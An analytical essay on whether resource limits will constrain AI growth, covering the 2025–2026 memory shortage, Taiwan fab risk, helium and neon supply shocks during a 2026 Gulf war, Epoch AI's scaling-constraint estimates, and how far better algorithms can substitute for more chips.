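The memory shortage is a better test of substitution than any single accident, because it has affected the whole industry for more than a year. It started with demand for high-bandwidth memory. The leading GPU systems contained less than 150 gigabytes of it in 2023, and Spencer and Singh expect them to contain more than 1,000 by 2027.

High-bandwidth memory is a form of DRAM made in the same factories as ordinary memory, but it needs three times as much wafer area per gigabyte. If a manufacturer moves 10% of its wafers from ordinary memory to high-bandwidth memory, it gives up 10% of its output and gets back only a third of that, so its total memory output falls by nearly 7%.

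By the second half of 2025, manufacturers could not keep up with demand. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, and stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks. The cap of about 25 GW of new AI servers a year dates from this period. This cap is roughly what the IEA's central projection requires, so the shortage rules out much faster growth but not the growth the agency expects.

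The shortage was still severe in late 2026. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, citing the research firm Counterpoint, reports that DRAM revenue in the third quarter was 369% higher than a year earlier. Shipments grew by only about 4% from the previous quarter, so nearly all of the quarter's growth came from higher prices. Flash storage became scarce too. Choi (2026), in *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record*, found that flash revenue rose by about 400% in a year on 14% more shipments, so average prices more than quadrupled.

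The price of ordinary memory had by then risen faster than that of high-bandwidth memory. Revenue from high-bandwidth memory nearly doubled in a year, but revenue from the standard memory in servers and PCs rose by 500%, according to a Chinese report on Counterpoint's figures, 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). Counterpoint attributes this to AI agents doing much of their work on ordinary processors. AI data centres used to install one such processor for every four GPUs and now install one for every two.

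AI accelerators therefore compete for wafers with the ordinary servers that work alongside them. DRAM sold for an average of $1.90 a gigabit in the third quarter. *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the research firm TrendForce expects the newest high-bandwidth memory to cost $3 to $5.50 a gigabit in 2027. That is 1.6 to 2.9 times the DRAM price, but each gigabit uses three times as much wafer, so a manufacturer would earn between about half as much and about the same from each wafer. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026) reports that SK hynix switched some of the capacity to ordinary memory when it had trouble getting its newest product approved by customers. Accelerator makers will probably have to pay more to keep other manufacturers from switching too.

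Phone and PC makers have lost out most. *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026) reports that smartphone production is shrinking as memory becomes more expensive, and that PC makers may get less memory in 2027 because memory manufacturers are moving capacity to servers. This is the clearest case so far of AI companies outbidding other buyers for a scarce resource.

It has cost them a great deal. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory and storage will take 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while total spending grows by half. For every $100 they spend in 2026, $53 goes to everything else. In 2027 that would become

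$150 × 0.32 = $48,

a fall of about 9%. The companies would spend far more overall but less on processors, buildings and power equipment combined. If memory is 47% of the capital cost in the earlier example of a data centre, a 16% rise in memory prices adds as much to its annual cost as a doubling of the price of electricity.

Memory prices are now rising more slowly. TrendForce expects ordinary DRAM prices to rise 10–15% in the last quarter of 2026, then by less each quarter until the increases reach 0–5% in late 2027. Prices would still end 2027 between 8% and 31% higher than they began it. The Korean report *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026) attributes the slowdown to long-term contracts, which cap the price of about half of all purchases, and to PC and phone makers, which cannot afford much more. The slowdown therefore does not mean that supply has caught up with demand.

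Forecasts of DRAM supply seem to conflict. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who expect supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30–50% over the next two to three quarters, while TrendForce expects total shipments to rise in the last quarter of 2026. Both could be right if manufacturers are making more memory but selling less of it to customers outside data centres.

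Other suppliers that already made high-bandwidth memory gained market share quickly. Samsung's share of revenue rose from 21% to 33% in a single quarter, while SK hynix's fell from 58% to 50%. In ordinary DRAM, the Chinese company CXMT increased its share from 5% to 9% in a year, according to 第一财经's *机构：新一代HBM价格将持续上涨 存储供应商四季度营收有望创新纪录* (2026). Taiwan's Nanya, which makes older types of memory that the leading companies are abandoning, increased its revenue by 60% in a quarter, though much of that came from higher prices.

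Adding to total supply takes longer. Counterpoint does not expect the main new factories to open until 2028, and the IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last at least until the end of 2027. Even after a tenfold rise in price, each factory still takes at least about two years to build. But the higher prices did lead companies to start building, which might not have been possible if the shortage were caused by depletion.

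### Losing Taiwan's factories

An earthquake, a blockade or a war could remove far more capacity than the memory shortage did. According to Miller, a magnitude 7.3 earthquake in 1999 stopped chip production in Taiwan for only a couple of days. The factories were fine, but power and transport failures delayed deliveries and halted assembly lines in the United States.

A 2021 report by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group, gives the best-known estimate of a longer loss. It estimated that a year without Taiwan's contract chip factories would cost electronics makers about $490 billion in revenue. If the loss were permanent, replacing the factories elsewhere would take at least three years and $350 billion. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion, or 10% of its annual output, but that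 figure includes damage to trade and finance as well as the loss of chips.

The $350 billion is less than half of what the leading cloud companies plan to invest in 2026, so money would probably not be the main obstacle, but the supply of machines might be. ASML sold 44 EUV machines in 2024. If, for illustration, replacing Taiwan's factories took 150 of them, ASML would need more than three years to build them at that rate, even if it sold none to anyone else. Training engineers could take as long, particularly if those in Taiwan could not leave.

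Suppose the world lost nine-tenths of its production of AI accelerators. If production has grown 2.6-fold a year, like Epoch AI's estimate of total computing capacity, such a loss would set it back by

ln 10 / ln 2.6 ≈ 2.4 years,

to its level in mid-2024. AI companies were already training and selling frontier models then, and the chips they had installed since would keep working for some years. A loss on this scale would be a disaster for the electronics industry and would stop AI's growth for a time, but the remaining production could still support a good deal of AI. The calculation assumes that the surviving factories could make accelerators and still get their own supplies, which a war that spread to Japan or South Korea would put in doubt.

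### Factories in Arizona, Japan, Korea and China

Governments are paying companies to spread production out. According to Media Tech Democracy, a Canadian research project, the US Congress approved about $52 billion to rebuild domestic chip-making. That is about 15% of the estimated cost of replacing Taiwan's factories. Stand.earth's *Clean Clicks or Dirty Chips?* reports that Intel and TSMC were building four factories in Arizona that would use as much electricity as 260,000 homes.

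TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. By October 2025 the factory was making wafers for Nvidia's AI accelerators, but TSMC had to send them to Taiwan for packaging, so losing Taiwan would still have stopped production of finished accelerators. TSMC has said about 30% of its most advanced capacity will eventually be in Arizona.

TSMC's first factory in Japan took less than two years to build, but it makes chips several generations too old for AI accelerators. Rapidus, a Japanese company with heavy government backing, planned to start mass-producing advanced chips in 2027, though it had never made chips commercially.

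South Korea is better placed in the short term. Samsung makes both advanced processors and high-bandwidth memory, and can package them together. Intel also makes advanced processors in Arizona. Both companies have struggled to get as many working chips from each wafer as TSMC does, and neither could simply take over its orders. A chip designed for one company's factories usually needs a redesign before another can make it, which can take a year or more. Orlov's point that chips are not interchangeable applies fully to AI accelerators.

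China has the strongest reason to build its own complete supply chain, because export controls bar it from buying EUV machines. Its chip makers use older lithography machines and print the finest layers in several passes, which takes longer and spoils more chips. The AI accelerators they make work, though Huawei's seem to use much more power than American ones. If the world lost EUV lithography, it could therefore still make AI chips, but fewer and less efficient ones.

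Making chips entirely within one country is much harder. In EconoFact's interview *Are Semiconductors the New Oil* (2022), Miller says that the Soviet Union put the first satellite and the first person into space but never mastered computing power. China has gone much further, with a large electronics market and decades of access to foreign technology. But its most advanced factories still rely on lithography machines from ASML and specialised chemicals from Japan, so no country has yet shown that it could make modern AI chips if world trade broke down.

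## Supply shocks since 2022 and what they did to chip production

Since 2022, chip makers have faced sudden cuts in their supply of several materials, though world trade has not broken down. If the chip supply chain is as fragile as Friedemann and Truthdig say, at least one of these cuts should have stopped an important factory. The 2026 war in the Persian Gulf is the hardest test so far, because it has gone on for months and threatened supplies of both a gas that chip factories use and the fuel that powers them.

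### Neon, quartz and China's export controls

| Shock | Share of world supply involved | Stocks | What filled the gap | Price | Chip output lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neon from Ukraine, 2022 | About half of the neon pure enough for chips | Weeks to months | Other suppliers, recycling, new plants in South Korea and China | Rose many times over on the spot market | None reported |
| Quartz from Spruce Pine, 2024 | 70–90% of the quartz pure enough for crucibles | Months | Stocks, until the mines reopened | Little change | None reported |
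| Gallium and germanium from China, since 2023 | 99% of refined gallium, about 60% of germanium | Varied by company | Stocks, recycling, resale through other countries | Gallium more than doubled and germanium more than tripled by late 2025 | None reported at advanced factories |
| Rare earths from China, since 2025 | Over 90% of refining | Weeks to months | Stocks and export licences | Yttrium rose more than fortyfold in 2025 | None reported at advanced factories |

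Neon is the main gas in the lasers of older lithography machines, which chip makers still use for most layers of an advanced chip. Two Ukrainian companies, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odesa, purified about half of the world's chip-grade supply until Russia's invasion forced both to stop. Chip makers were partly prepared, because neon prices had also jumped after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. By October 2022, SK hynix was getting about 40% of its neon from within South Korea. A country needs no special deposit to produce neon, because air contains it and large plants that already separate air into oxygen and nitrogen can add equipment to collect it.

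At the end of September 2024, Hurricane Helene flooded Spruce Pine, the North Carolina town whose mines supply most of the quartz used in crucibles. The two mining companies restarted within weeks, and wafer makers had months of stock. The interruption was therefore too short to show much about what would happen if the mines closed for good.

China has required export licences for gallium and germanium since August 2023, and it banned their sale to the United States in December 2024. It extended the licence requirement to seven rare earths in April 2025 and issued much wider rules that October. After a trade truce, China suspended the ban and the October rules until November 2026 but kept the earlier licensing system.

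The rare-earth controls stopped production at car factories rather than chip factories. A shortage of magnets closed a Ford plant in Chicago for a week in May 2025 and interrupted Suzuki's production of the Swift. Chip makers were more exposed to the price of yttrium, which toolmakers use to coat the inside of etching machines. China chose how many licences to grant, so the effects of these controls are weak evidence of what a complete cut-off would do.

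### How the Gulf war cut off a third of the world's helium

The war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Chan (2026), in *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar*, reports that Qatar's state gas company stopped production on 2 March after Iranian drone attacks. Two days later it declared force majeure, meaning that events beyond its control kept it from supplying its customers. Qatar had produced about a third of the world's helium.

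Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Gulf. That alone would have stopped most of Qatar's helium production. Scientific American's *The AI boom is dangerously dependent on helium* explains that two of the country's three helium plants run on waste gas from plants that make liquefied natural gas (LNG). When tankers cannot leave, the LNG storage tanks fill up, the LNG plants shut down, and helium production stops too.

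Further strikes on 18 and 19 March caused damage that the company said would take years to repair and would cut its yearly helium exports by 14%. Qatar supplies a third of the world's helium, so the loss is about 5% of world supply. Most of Qatar's remaining exports could resume fairly soon after the strait reopened.

Phil Kornbluth, a helium consultant, estimated that the immediate shortage was also smaller than the headlines suggested, because producers had been able to supply about 15% more than customers wanted:

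30% lost − 15% spare = a net shortage of about 15%.

Russia and China then made the helium shortage worse. Russia restricted its exports in April, according to St. John (2026), in *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*. China stopped its own on 10 July, which Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban*, took as a sign that Beijing expected the trouble to last. In March, Kornbluth had thought that Qatar might at best resume some production within about six weeks, but eight months into the war, Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) reported that about 30% of world supply was still missing.

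None of these supply shocks was caused by depletion. Chan cites US Geological Survey estimates of 8.5 billion cubic metres of recoverable helium in the United States and 31.3 billion in the rest of the world. World production is roughly 180 million cubic metres a year, so the total would last more than 200 years at that rate. But companies get most of their helium by processing natural gas, so a lasting fall in gas production would reduce the helium supply however much was left underground.

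### Why chip makers need it and cannot store much

Chip factories' most important use of helium is in etching, the step that removes unwanted material to leave the tiny structures of a circuit. A factory may etch each wafer hundreds of times. Etching heats the wafer, and features etched at 150°C come out shaped differently from those etched at 100°C. Factories cool the wafer by blowing helium across its back, because helium carries heat away quickly and does not react with anything. They also use helium to find leaks and to carry other gases into the machines. According to Kara's *Helium Supply Shock and Semiconductor Volatility* (2026), they use it to cool parts of EUV lithography machines as well.

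Argon and nitrogen are much cheaper, but they cool less well, so a factory using them would process fewer wafers an hour. Mike Corbett of Linx Consulting told Scientific American that chip makers would have switched already if a cheaper gas worked. Moses Chan, a physicist at Penn State, told Marketplace that neon could work but might cost 10,000 times as much.

Helium accounts for less than 1% of the cost of a processed wafer, so doubling its price adds less than 1% to that cost, while a stopped factory loses all of its sales. Spot prices doubled in the first three weeks of the war, but only about 2% of helium normally trades on the spot market. Nippon Sanso's list prices are a better guide to what chip makers paid. The company, Japan's largest supplier of industrial gases, announced an average rise of more than 30% from July, according to DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve*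 (2026). That would add less than 0.3% to the cost of a wafer.

Companies ship helium as a liquid in insulated containers that keep it cold enough for 35 to 48 days. After that it warms up, turns back into gas and escapes through safety valves. The world has about 2,000 of these containers, which cost around $1 million each, and the war trapped about 200 of them in the Middle East. Other countries could not send more helium to Asia until suppliers had moved containers to where they could fill them.

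Helium lasts much longer when stored as a gas. Even at 1% a month, the high end of the leakage estimates in Scientific American, a tank would lose only about 11% in a year. But storage space is scarce. DW's *Iran war triggers helium shortage, hits semiconductor supply* (2026) reports that only four underground caverns in the world store helium, three in Texas and one in Germany, and that most liquid-helium sites have tanks for no more than a week's production. The US government sold its own large reserve in 2024.

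### Why the factories did not run out

In *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, Hsiao (2026) found that Taiwan bought nearly 88% of its rare gases, a group that includes helium and neon, from Qatar in 2025. South Korea relied on Qatar for about 65% of its helium. Without replacement supplies, both countries should have been in serious trouble by summer.

Kara puts the emergency stocks of East Asian chip factories at 60 to 90 days. How long such a stock lasts depends on how much of the normal supply has stopped:

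days until the stock runs out = days of stock / share of deliveries lost.

| Deliveries lost | Where the figure comes from | Time until 60–90 days of stock runs out |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Nothing arrives at all | 60–90 days |
| 88% | Taiwan loses everything from Qatar and replaces none of it | 68–102 days |
| 65% | South Korea does the same | 92–138 days |
| 15% | Kornbluth's net world shortage, shared equally | 400–600 days |

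Based on the figures in the second and third rows, the stocks would have run out between May and July, or a few weeks later counting the helium already at sea. Since the factories kept running after that, they must have found replacements or needed less.

Much of the replacement supply came from the United States. *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026) reports that by mid-July all three were buying more of their noble gases, including helium, from American suppliers than from any other country's. Chip factories can need months to approve gas from a new supplier, because impurities ruin chips, so it helped to have several approved suppliers before the war. TSMC told investors that it had several, in its *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

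Chip makers also had high priority. In a shortage, gas companies ration helium by importance, and hospitals and chip factories rank far above party balloons. Chip-making uses about 24% of the world's helium, by Kara's figure. If demand is 100 units and a 15% shortage leaves 85, chip makers can still get their full 24. That leaves 61 units for everyone else, about 20% less than the 76 they wanted. Without the earlier oversupply, their shortfall would have been about 39%. If a gas company put chip makers ahead of everyone, including hospitals, it could still supply them in full after losing three-quarters of its helium.

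Recycling may have helped the largest companies most. *The Iran War's Helium disconnect Update*, Hutcheson's analysis for the research firm TechInsights, reports that TSMC recovers 80–90% of the helium it uses. At that rate, a factory needs only a tenth to a fifth as much new gas, and its stocks last five to ten times as long. Corbett said that chip makers were not using closed-loop recycling, but he may have been describing ordinary practice in the industry, since most factories have vented helium because they considered it cheap.

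### Imported gas and the electricity supply

Losing Qatar's LNG could have done more damage than losing its helium. Taiwan makes nearly half of its electricity from natural gas and imports almost all of that gas. Before the war, about a third came from Qatar, and the island had storage for less than two weeks' use. It had also closed its last nuclear reactor in May 2025. South Korea was safer because gas provided a little over a quarter of its electricity, about 15% of that gas came from Qatar, and the country had large coal and nuclear plants to fall back on.

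An electricity shortage is harder for a chip maker to manage than a helium shortage, because no company can store three months' supply of electricity. In April, TSMC could tell investors only that the government had secured enough LNG "through at least May" and was looking for more in other regions.

Taiwan evidently found the gas it needed. TSMC's factories ran at a higher share of their capacity in the second quarter than in the first, which would have been very difficult with long or frequent power cuts. But exporters elsewhere still had gas to sell. If they had also been short, Taiwan would have had to choose between its chip factories and other users of electricity.

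### What forecasters expected

In late March, Heise's *Blocked Strait of Hormuz* relayed a New York Times warning that TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix might struggle to keep their production lines running. A month later, the consultancy Oxford Economics wrote in *Chip sector has enough helium, for now* (2026) that it did not expect severe disruption, because other countries also produced helium, and the top chip makers had reserves and recycling equipment and could easily outbid other industries. It added that a long war would increase the strain and that one missing input could still halt a production line.

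The more pessimistic forecasts came in the summer. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, called helium an overlooked bottleneck in June, according to Zafar's *Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan Warned Helium Could Choke AI Chips in June* (2026). Kara's report of 9 June was the most pessimistic. It said that East Asian chip factories had almost run out of helium stocks by late May, and predicted that waits for lower-priority consumer chips would exceed a year in the third quarter. It also predicted a shortage of finished AI accelerators over the following three to twelve months, because the South Korean factories that make high-bandwidth memory would run short of helium.

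Kara's claim about stocks seems to leave out new deliveries. Ninety days from 2 March is 31 May, so a factory would have used up its stock by then only if it had received no helium at all. The report also attributes part of the loss to ships that carried helium around southern Africa to avoid Hormuz, a detour long enough for the gas to boil off. But a ship from Qatar has to pass through the strait to leave the Gulf, and East Asia is in the opposite direction from Africa.

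Oxford Economics came closer because it asked who would go without and treated stocks as one of several defences. Its forecast also held up even though the disruption lasted much longer than the word "now" in its title suggested.

### What happened to TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix

TSMC had revenue of $35.9 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $40.2 billion in the second and $46.7 billion in the third. Third-quarter revenue was 41% higher than a year earlier (Nordqvist, *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*, 2026), and the company expected at least $52.3 billion in the fourth. In April it had forecast growth of more than 30% for the year, and by July it had raised this to slightly above 40% (TSMC, *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026).

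TSMC charges more for chips made with its newest process, so its revenue can rise without any increase in output. The rise in capacity use is better evidence, because a helium shortage would have left machines idle, and TSMC's were busier than before. Its chairman, C.C. Wei, said in July that a lack of packaging capacity was limiting his customers' growth. In October he said that demand was still well above supply and that nearly 20 factories were under construction, according to 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*. TSMC would be unlikely to build so many factories if it expected to run out of helium, which they all need.

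The cost was small too. In April, TSMC warned that higher prices for chemicals and gases might reduce its profits. In July, it listed its newest process, its overseas factories and exchange rates as pressures on its profits, but not gas. Hutcheson reports that GlobalFoundries, an American chip maker that does not make the most advanced chips, expected helium to reduce its profit margin by about half a percentage point in each remaining quarter of 2026.

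There is less direct evidence for the two Korean companies. SK hynix said in March that there was "almost no chance" of being affected, though it had reason to reassure its customers. Hutcheson writes that Samsung and SK hynix had reported limited stocks, but ten weeks into the war he found no measurable effect on the industry's production or sales.

The best evidence for the months after that is the 4% rise in industry-wide DRAM shipments in the third quarter. Samsung and SK hynix make roughly two-thirds of the world's DRAM. If both had shipped 10% less, the other manufacturers together would have had to ship nearly a third more to produce that rise, which is not plausible in three months. The two companies also could not have made up for a large fall in production by selling from stock, because memory stocks were already down to a few weeks' supply when the war began.

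A loss of one or two per cent would be much harder to detect. Memory was already scarce before the war, so high prices and long waits are not evidence that the disruption to helium supply made the shortage slightly worse.

Smaller buyers had more trouble. Polar Semiconductor, a chip maker in Minnesota, buys from three helium suppliers, and one of them restricted deliveries. Kara reports that large hard drives, which manufacturers fill with helium so that the discs spin with less drag, became 20–50% more expensive. AI companies buy many of these drives, so their demand may account for part of the increase. As late as November, Sophia Hayes, a chemist at Washington University in St. Louis, told Marketplace that she had not heard of any company shutting a plant for lack of helium.

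Kara's prediction of an accelerator shortage runs until June 2027 and could still come true, but the evidence by October did not support it. TSMC's high-performance computing business, which includes AI accelerators, brought in about $31.8 billion in the third quarter, 20% more than in the second.

### How much can anyone learn from shocks that chip makers survived?

Five shocks without a major stoppage may sound like a lot, but it is a small sample. Suppose each had the same chance p of stopping advanced chip production, and they were independent of one another. The chance of surviving all five would be (1 − p)⁵, which stays above 5% until p reaches

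1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 45%.

Counting survived shocks therefore cannot rule out a risk as high as nearly 50%. How chip makers survived is more informative. They had stockpiles, other suppliers, and enough money and priority to take materials from other users, and they would probably have the same advantages in the next similar shock.

Friedemann mainly fears the lasting loss of a sole supplier, and none of the five shocks caused one. Ukraine had about half of the neon market and Qatar a third of the helium market. Spruce Pine came closer to a monopoly but was back in production within weeks. The shocks are strong evidence against the idea that any serious disturbance will stop chip-making, but they don't show what would happen if ASML could no longer build lithography machines.

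They also tell us little about several losses at once. In 2026, Asian chip makers could turn to the United States because its gas fields, ports and helium plants were working and it was willing to export. Russia and China had both restricted their exports to protect domestic users. Hutcheson's figures for 2025 give the United States and Canada 46% of world helium production and Qatar 33%. If both sources had been unavailable, Asia and Europe would have had to share

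100% − 46% − 33% = 21%

of normal world production, less than the 24% that chip makers use worldwide. American factories would still have had their domestic supply, but those in Taiwan and South Korea might have run short even if every hospital and laboratory had given up its share. A power shortage in Taiwan at the same time would have made the helium question irrelevant, since factories without electricity don't need any.

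Stocks can only delay the effects of a permanent loss of supply. Neon is the closest example of such a loss. Mariupol has been under Russian occupation since 2022, and chip makers have replaced the neon that Ingas used to supply. They could do so because neon comes from the air. Air also contains helium, but so little that extracting it would cost far more than taking it from natural gas.

If a permanent loss came gradually, chip makers could still go on for a long time. Suppose world helium production fell by 3% a year along with natural gas, and chip makers were always served first. If their needs stayed the same, total production would not fall to 24% of today's level for

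ln 0.24 / ln 0.97 ≈ 47 years.

If their needs grew by 5% a year, they would have about 18 years. Better recycling would raise both figures. This assumes that gas companies could keep running their plants and shipping helium throughout, which many collapse writers doubt.

Chip makers do not always become more careful after a shock. Taiwan's dependence on Qatar for rare gases rose from 46% to 88% in the four years to 2025, a period that included the neon shortage. Wang (2026), in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk*, points out that the switch to American helium has reduced that dependence but created a new one on the United States.

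## Studies of how far AI can grow before limits bind

Chip production kept growing through those shocks, but AI can grow only as fast as its scarcest input, which might be chips, power or something else. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024) is the best-known study of which input will run short first. The computing used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, and Epoch AI asked whether that growth could physically continue until 2030.

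### Four constraints on the largest training run

For each constraint, Epoch AI estimated the supply in 2030, worked out how much of it one developer could get, and converted that share into the largest training run it could support. It based its supply estimates mostly on manufacturers' plans and industry forecasts. Because nearly every input was uncertain, it ran the calculation many times with randomly chosen values and gave the results as ranges.

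| Constraint | What one developer could use by 2030 | Largest training run (calculations) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | Equivalent of 20–400 million Nvidia H100s | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Does not depend on supply | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

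Latency is the time signals take to pass through a model and between chips. A model trains on data in batches, and each batch has to finish before the next can start, so the delays add up. Beyond a certain size, a training run could not finish within nine months, however many chips the developer owned.

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ calculations would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 needed, about the same increase as from GPT-2, which could write only rudimentary text, to GPT-4. Epoch expected power to run short first, then chips.

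The margin for power was thin. Meta had trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,000 GPUs, which needed 27 MW. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger, but Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to halve the power, and runs to last three times as long:

27 MW × 5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5.6 GW.

On the supply side, it expected US data centres to reach 90 GW of capacity by 2030, with 60 GW of that going to uses other than AI. The largest AI company might control a third of the remaining 30 GW and put 80% of its share into one run:

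30 GW × 0.33 × 0.8 ≈ 8 GW.

The 80% may be too high. In later work with EPRI, Epoch AI found that training, experiments and inference each accounted for about a third of AI's power demand. If a developer could spare only a third of its capacity for one run, it would have 3.3 GW, enough for about 1.2 × 10²⁹ calculations. At fourfold growth a year, the shortfall would delay the 2030 run by less than five months.

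Developers could also pay for new power plants themselves. Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 this would cost about 40% as much as the chips. The United States added a net 250 GW of gas plants between 2000 and 2010, so large expansions have a precedent. However, new transmission lines typically take about ten years.

Data was the most uncertain constraint. If developers ran out of human writing, they could have AI models produce training text and keep only the best. Epoch AI guessed that this would roughly double the computing a training run needs, equivalent to six months of growth. It acknowledged that too much AI-written text could make models worse, as Heinberg fears, and left such text out of its estimates.

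### How the 2024 estimates compare with later events

| Epoch AI's estimate in 2024 | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| A single campus could have 1–5 GW by 2030 | New Carlisle passed 1 GW in 2026 |
| Training runs grow about fourfold a year, from 5 × 10²⁵ calculations in 2024 | Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ in 2025, ahead of the trend, but no larger run is publicly known |
| AI chip production grows 30–100% a year and each chip gets 44% faster, so computing power grows 1.9- to 2.9-fold | Growth of about 2.5-fold a year |
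| US AI data centres grow about 47% a year from 3 GW at the end of 2023 | About 5 GW in 2025 |
| Packaging and high-bandwidth memory limit chip supply | Packaging was the tightest limit in 2025, then memory |

These comparisons support the study's method, though they cover less than half of the period to 2030. To get from Grok 4 to a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ calculations by the end of 2030, developers would have to roughly triple the size of training runs each year, which is slower than the fourfold growth Epoch AI tested.

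They would also need enough chips. A run of that size takes almost 20 million H100 equivalents, and Epoch AI assumed that one developer could get about a fifth of the world's supply, so the total would have to reach about 100 million. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total sold at more than 15 million. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) adds that these chips need over 10 GW of power. The total would reach 100 million in early 2028 if it grew 2.5-fold a year, or in the autumn of 2030 if it grew 1.5-fold a year.

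The study's ranking of power ahead of chips is harder to judge. Power shortages have delayed many American sites, while the memory shortage has limited how many AI servers the world can make. China has plenty of power and too few chips, so which constraint binds first depends on the country.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in 2025, returned to the question and concluded that growth would probably continue until 2030, including growth in investment. The 2024 study had left open whether companies would choose to spend the money. The 2025 report included shortages of chips or energy, a change in investors' mood, and tight regulation among the most credible reasons for a slowdown. Like the IEA's projections, both studies assume a working economy, so neither can refute a forecast of collapse.

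### Slower growth and the length of the delay

In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

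Sixfold growth was never likely to last. It came from the rush to buy Nvidia's new H100 after the launch of ChatGPT, when AI chips were a small part of the chip industry's output and manufacturers could switch production to them. The slowdown is therefore weak evidence that resources are running out, but it does make a difference to the timetable. If growth multiplies computing power by g each year, a hundredfold increase takes

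t = ln 100 / ln g years.

| Growth a year | When this would apply | Years to grow a hundredfold | Date, counting from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | A return to the pace of 2023 | 2.6 | Mid-2029 |
| 2.5-fold | The pace since 2024 continues | 5 | End of 2031 |
| 1.5-fold | A severe slowdown | 11 | Spring 2038 |
| 1.4-fold | Factories never make more gigawatts of chips than now, but efficiency improves by 40% a year | 14 | Mid-2040 |

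A hundredfold increase is half of the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, if each tenfold step counts equally. Supporters of "energy descent" expect oil production to start falling before 2040. For the hundredfold increase to come after 2040, growth would have to stay below about 42% a year. A permanent freeze in the chip industry's output would slow growth just enough, and a financial crash followed by years of weak investment could also slow it enough.

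Growth in the computing power used for the largest training runs will probably slow more than growth in the chip supply. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used for these runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued while the world's total computing power grew only 2.5-fold a year, the largest run's share of the total would double every year, for example from 1% in 2025 to 32% in 2030.

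### Better algorithms and the chips needed to find them

Chips are only one way to make AI more capable. Earlier research by Epoch AI found that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed to train a language model to a given level about every eight months. That is the same as having 2.8 times as many chips each year. If chips grew by only 1.5-fold a year and algorithms kept up this pace, their combined effect would grow

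1.5 × 2.8 = 4.2-fold a year,

and a hundredfold increase would take about three years instead of 11. Even with no growth in chips at all, it would take four and a half.

The main objection is that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need chips. The eight-month figure comes from years when the supply of chips was growing fast, and progress might be slower without that growth. In Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, the two inputs appear in a simple formula:

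software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45.

With half the computing power and the same labour, progress would fall to 0.5^0.45 ≈ 73% of its former rate. Researchers could make up the difference with 76% more labour. But AI agents now do a growing share of the labour, and they run on chips too. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's researchers had recently doubled their spending on coding agents roughly every month. If AI did all of the research, halving the supply of chips would halve both inputs, and progress would halve as well.

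The best evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do and whose staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

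Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Tadepalli also argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would buy more chips for their experiments, and that accounting for these purchases reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. Epoch AI's estimate that Anthropic's spending on computing grows fourfold a year makes this argument plausible. If Tadepalli is right, a shortage of chips would considerably slow algorithmic progress, so better algorithms can only partly substitute for more chips.

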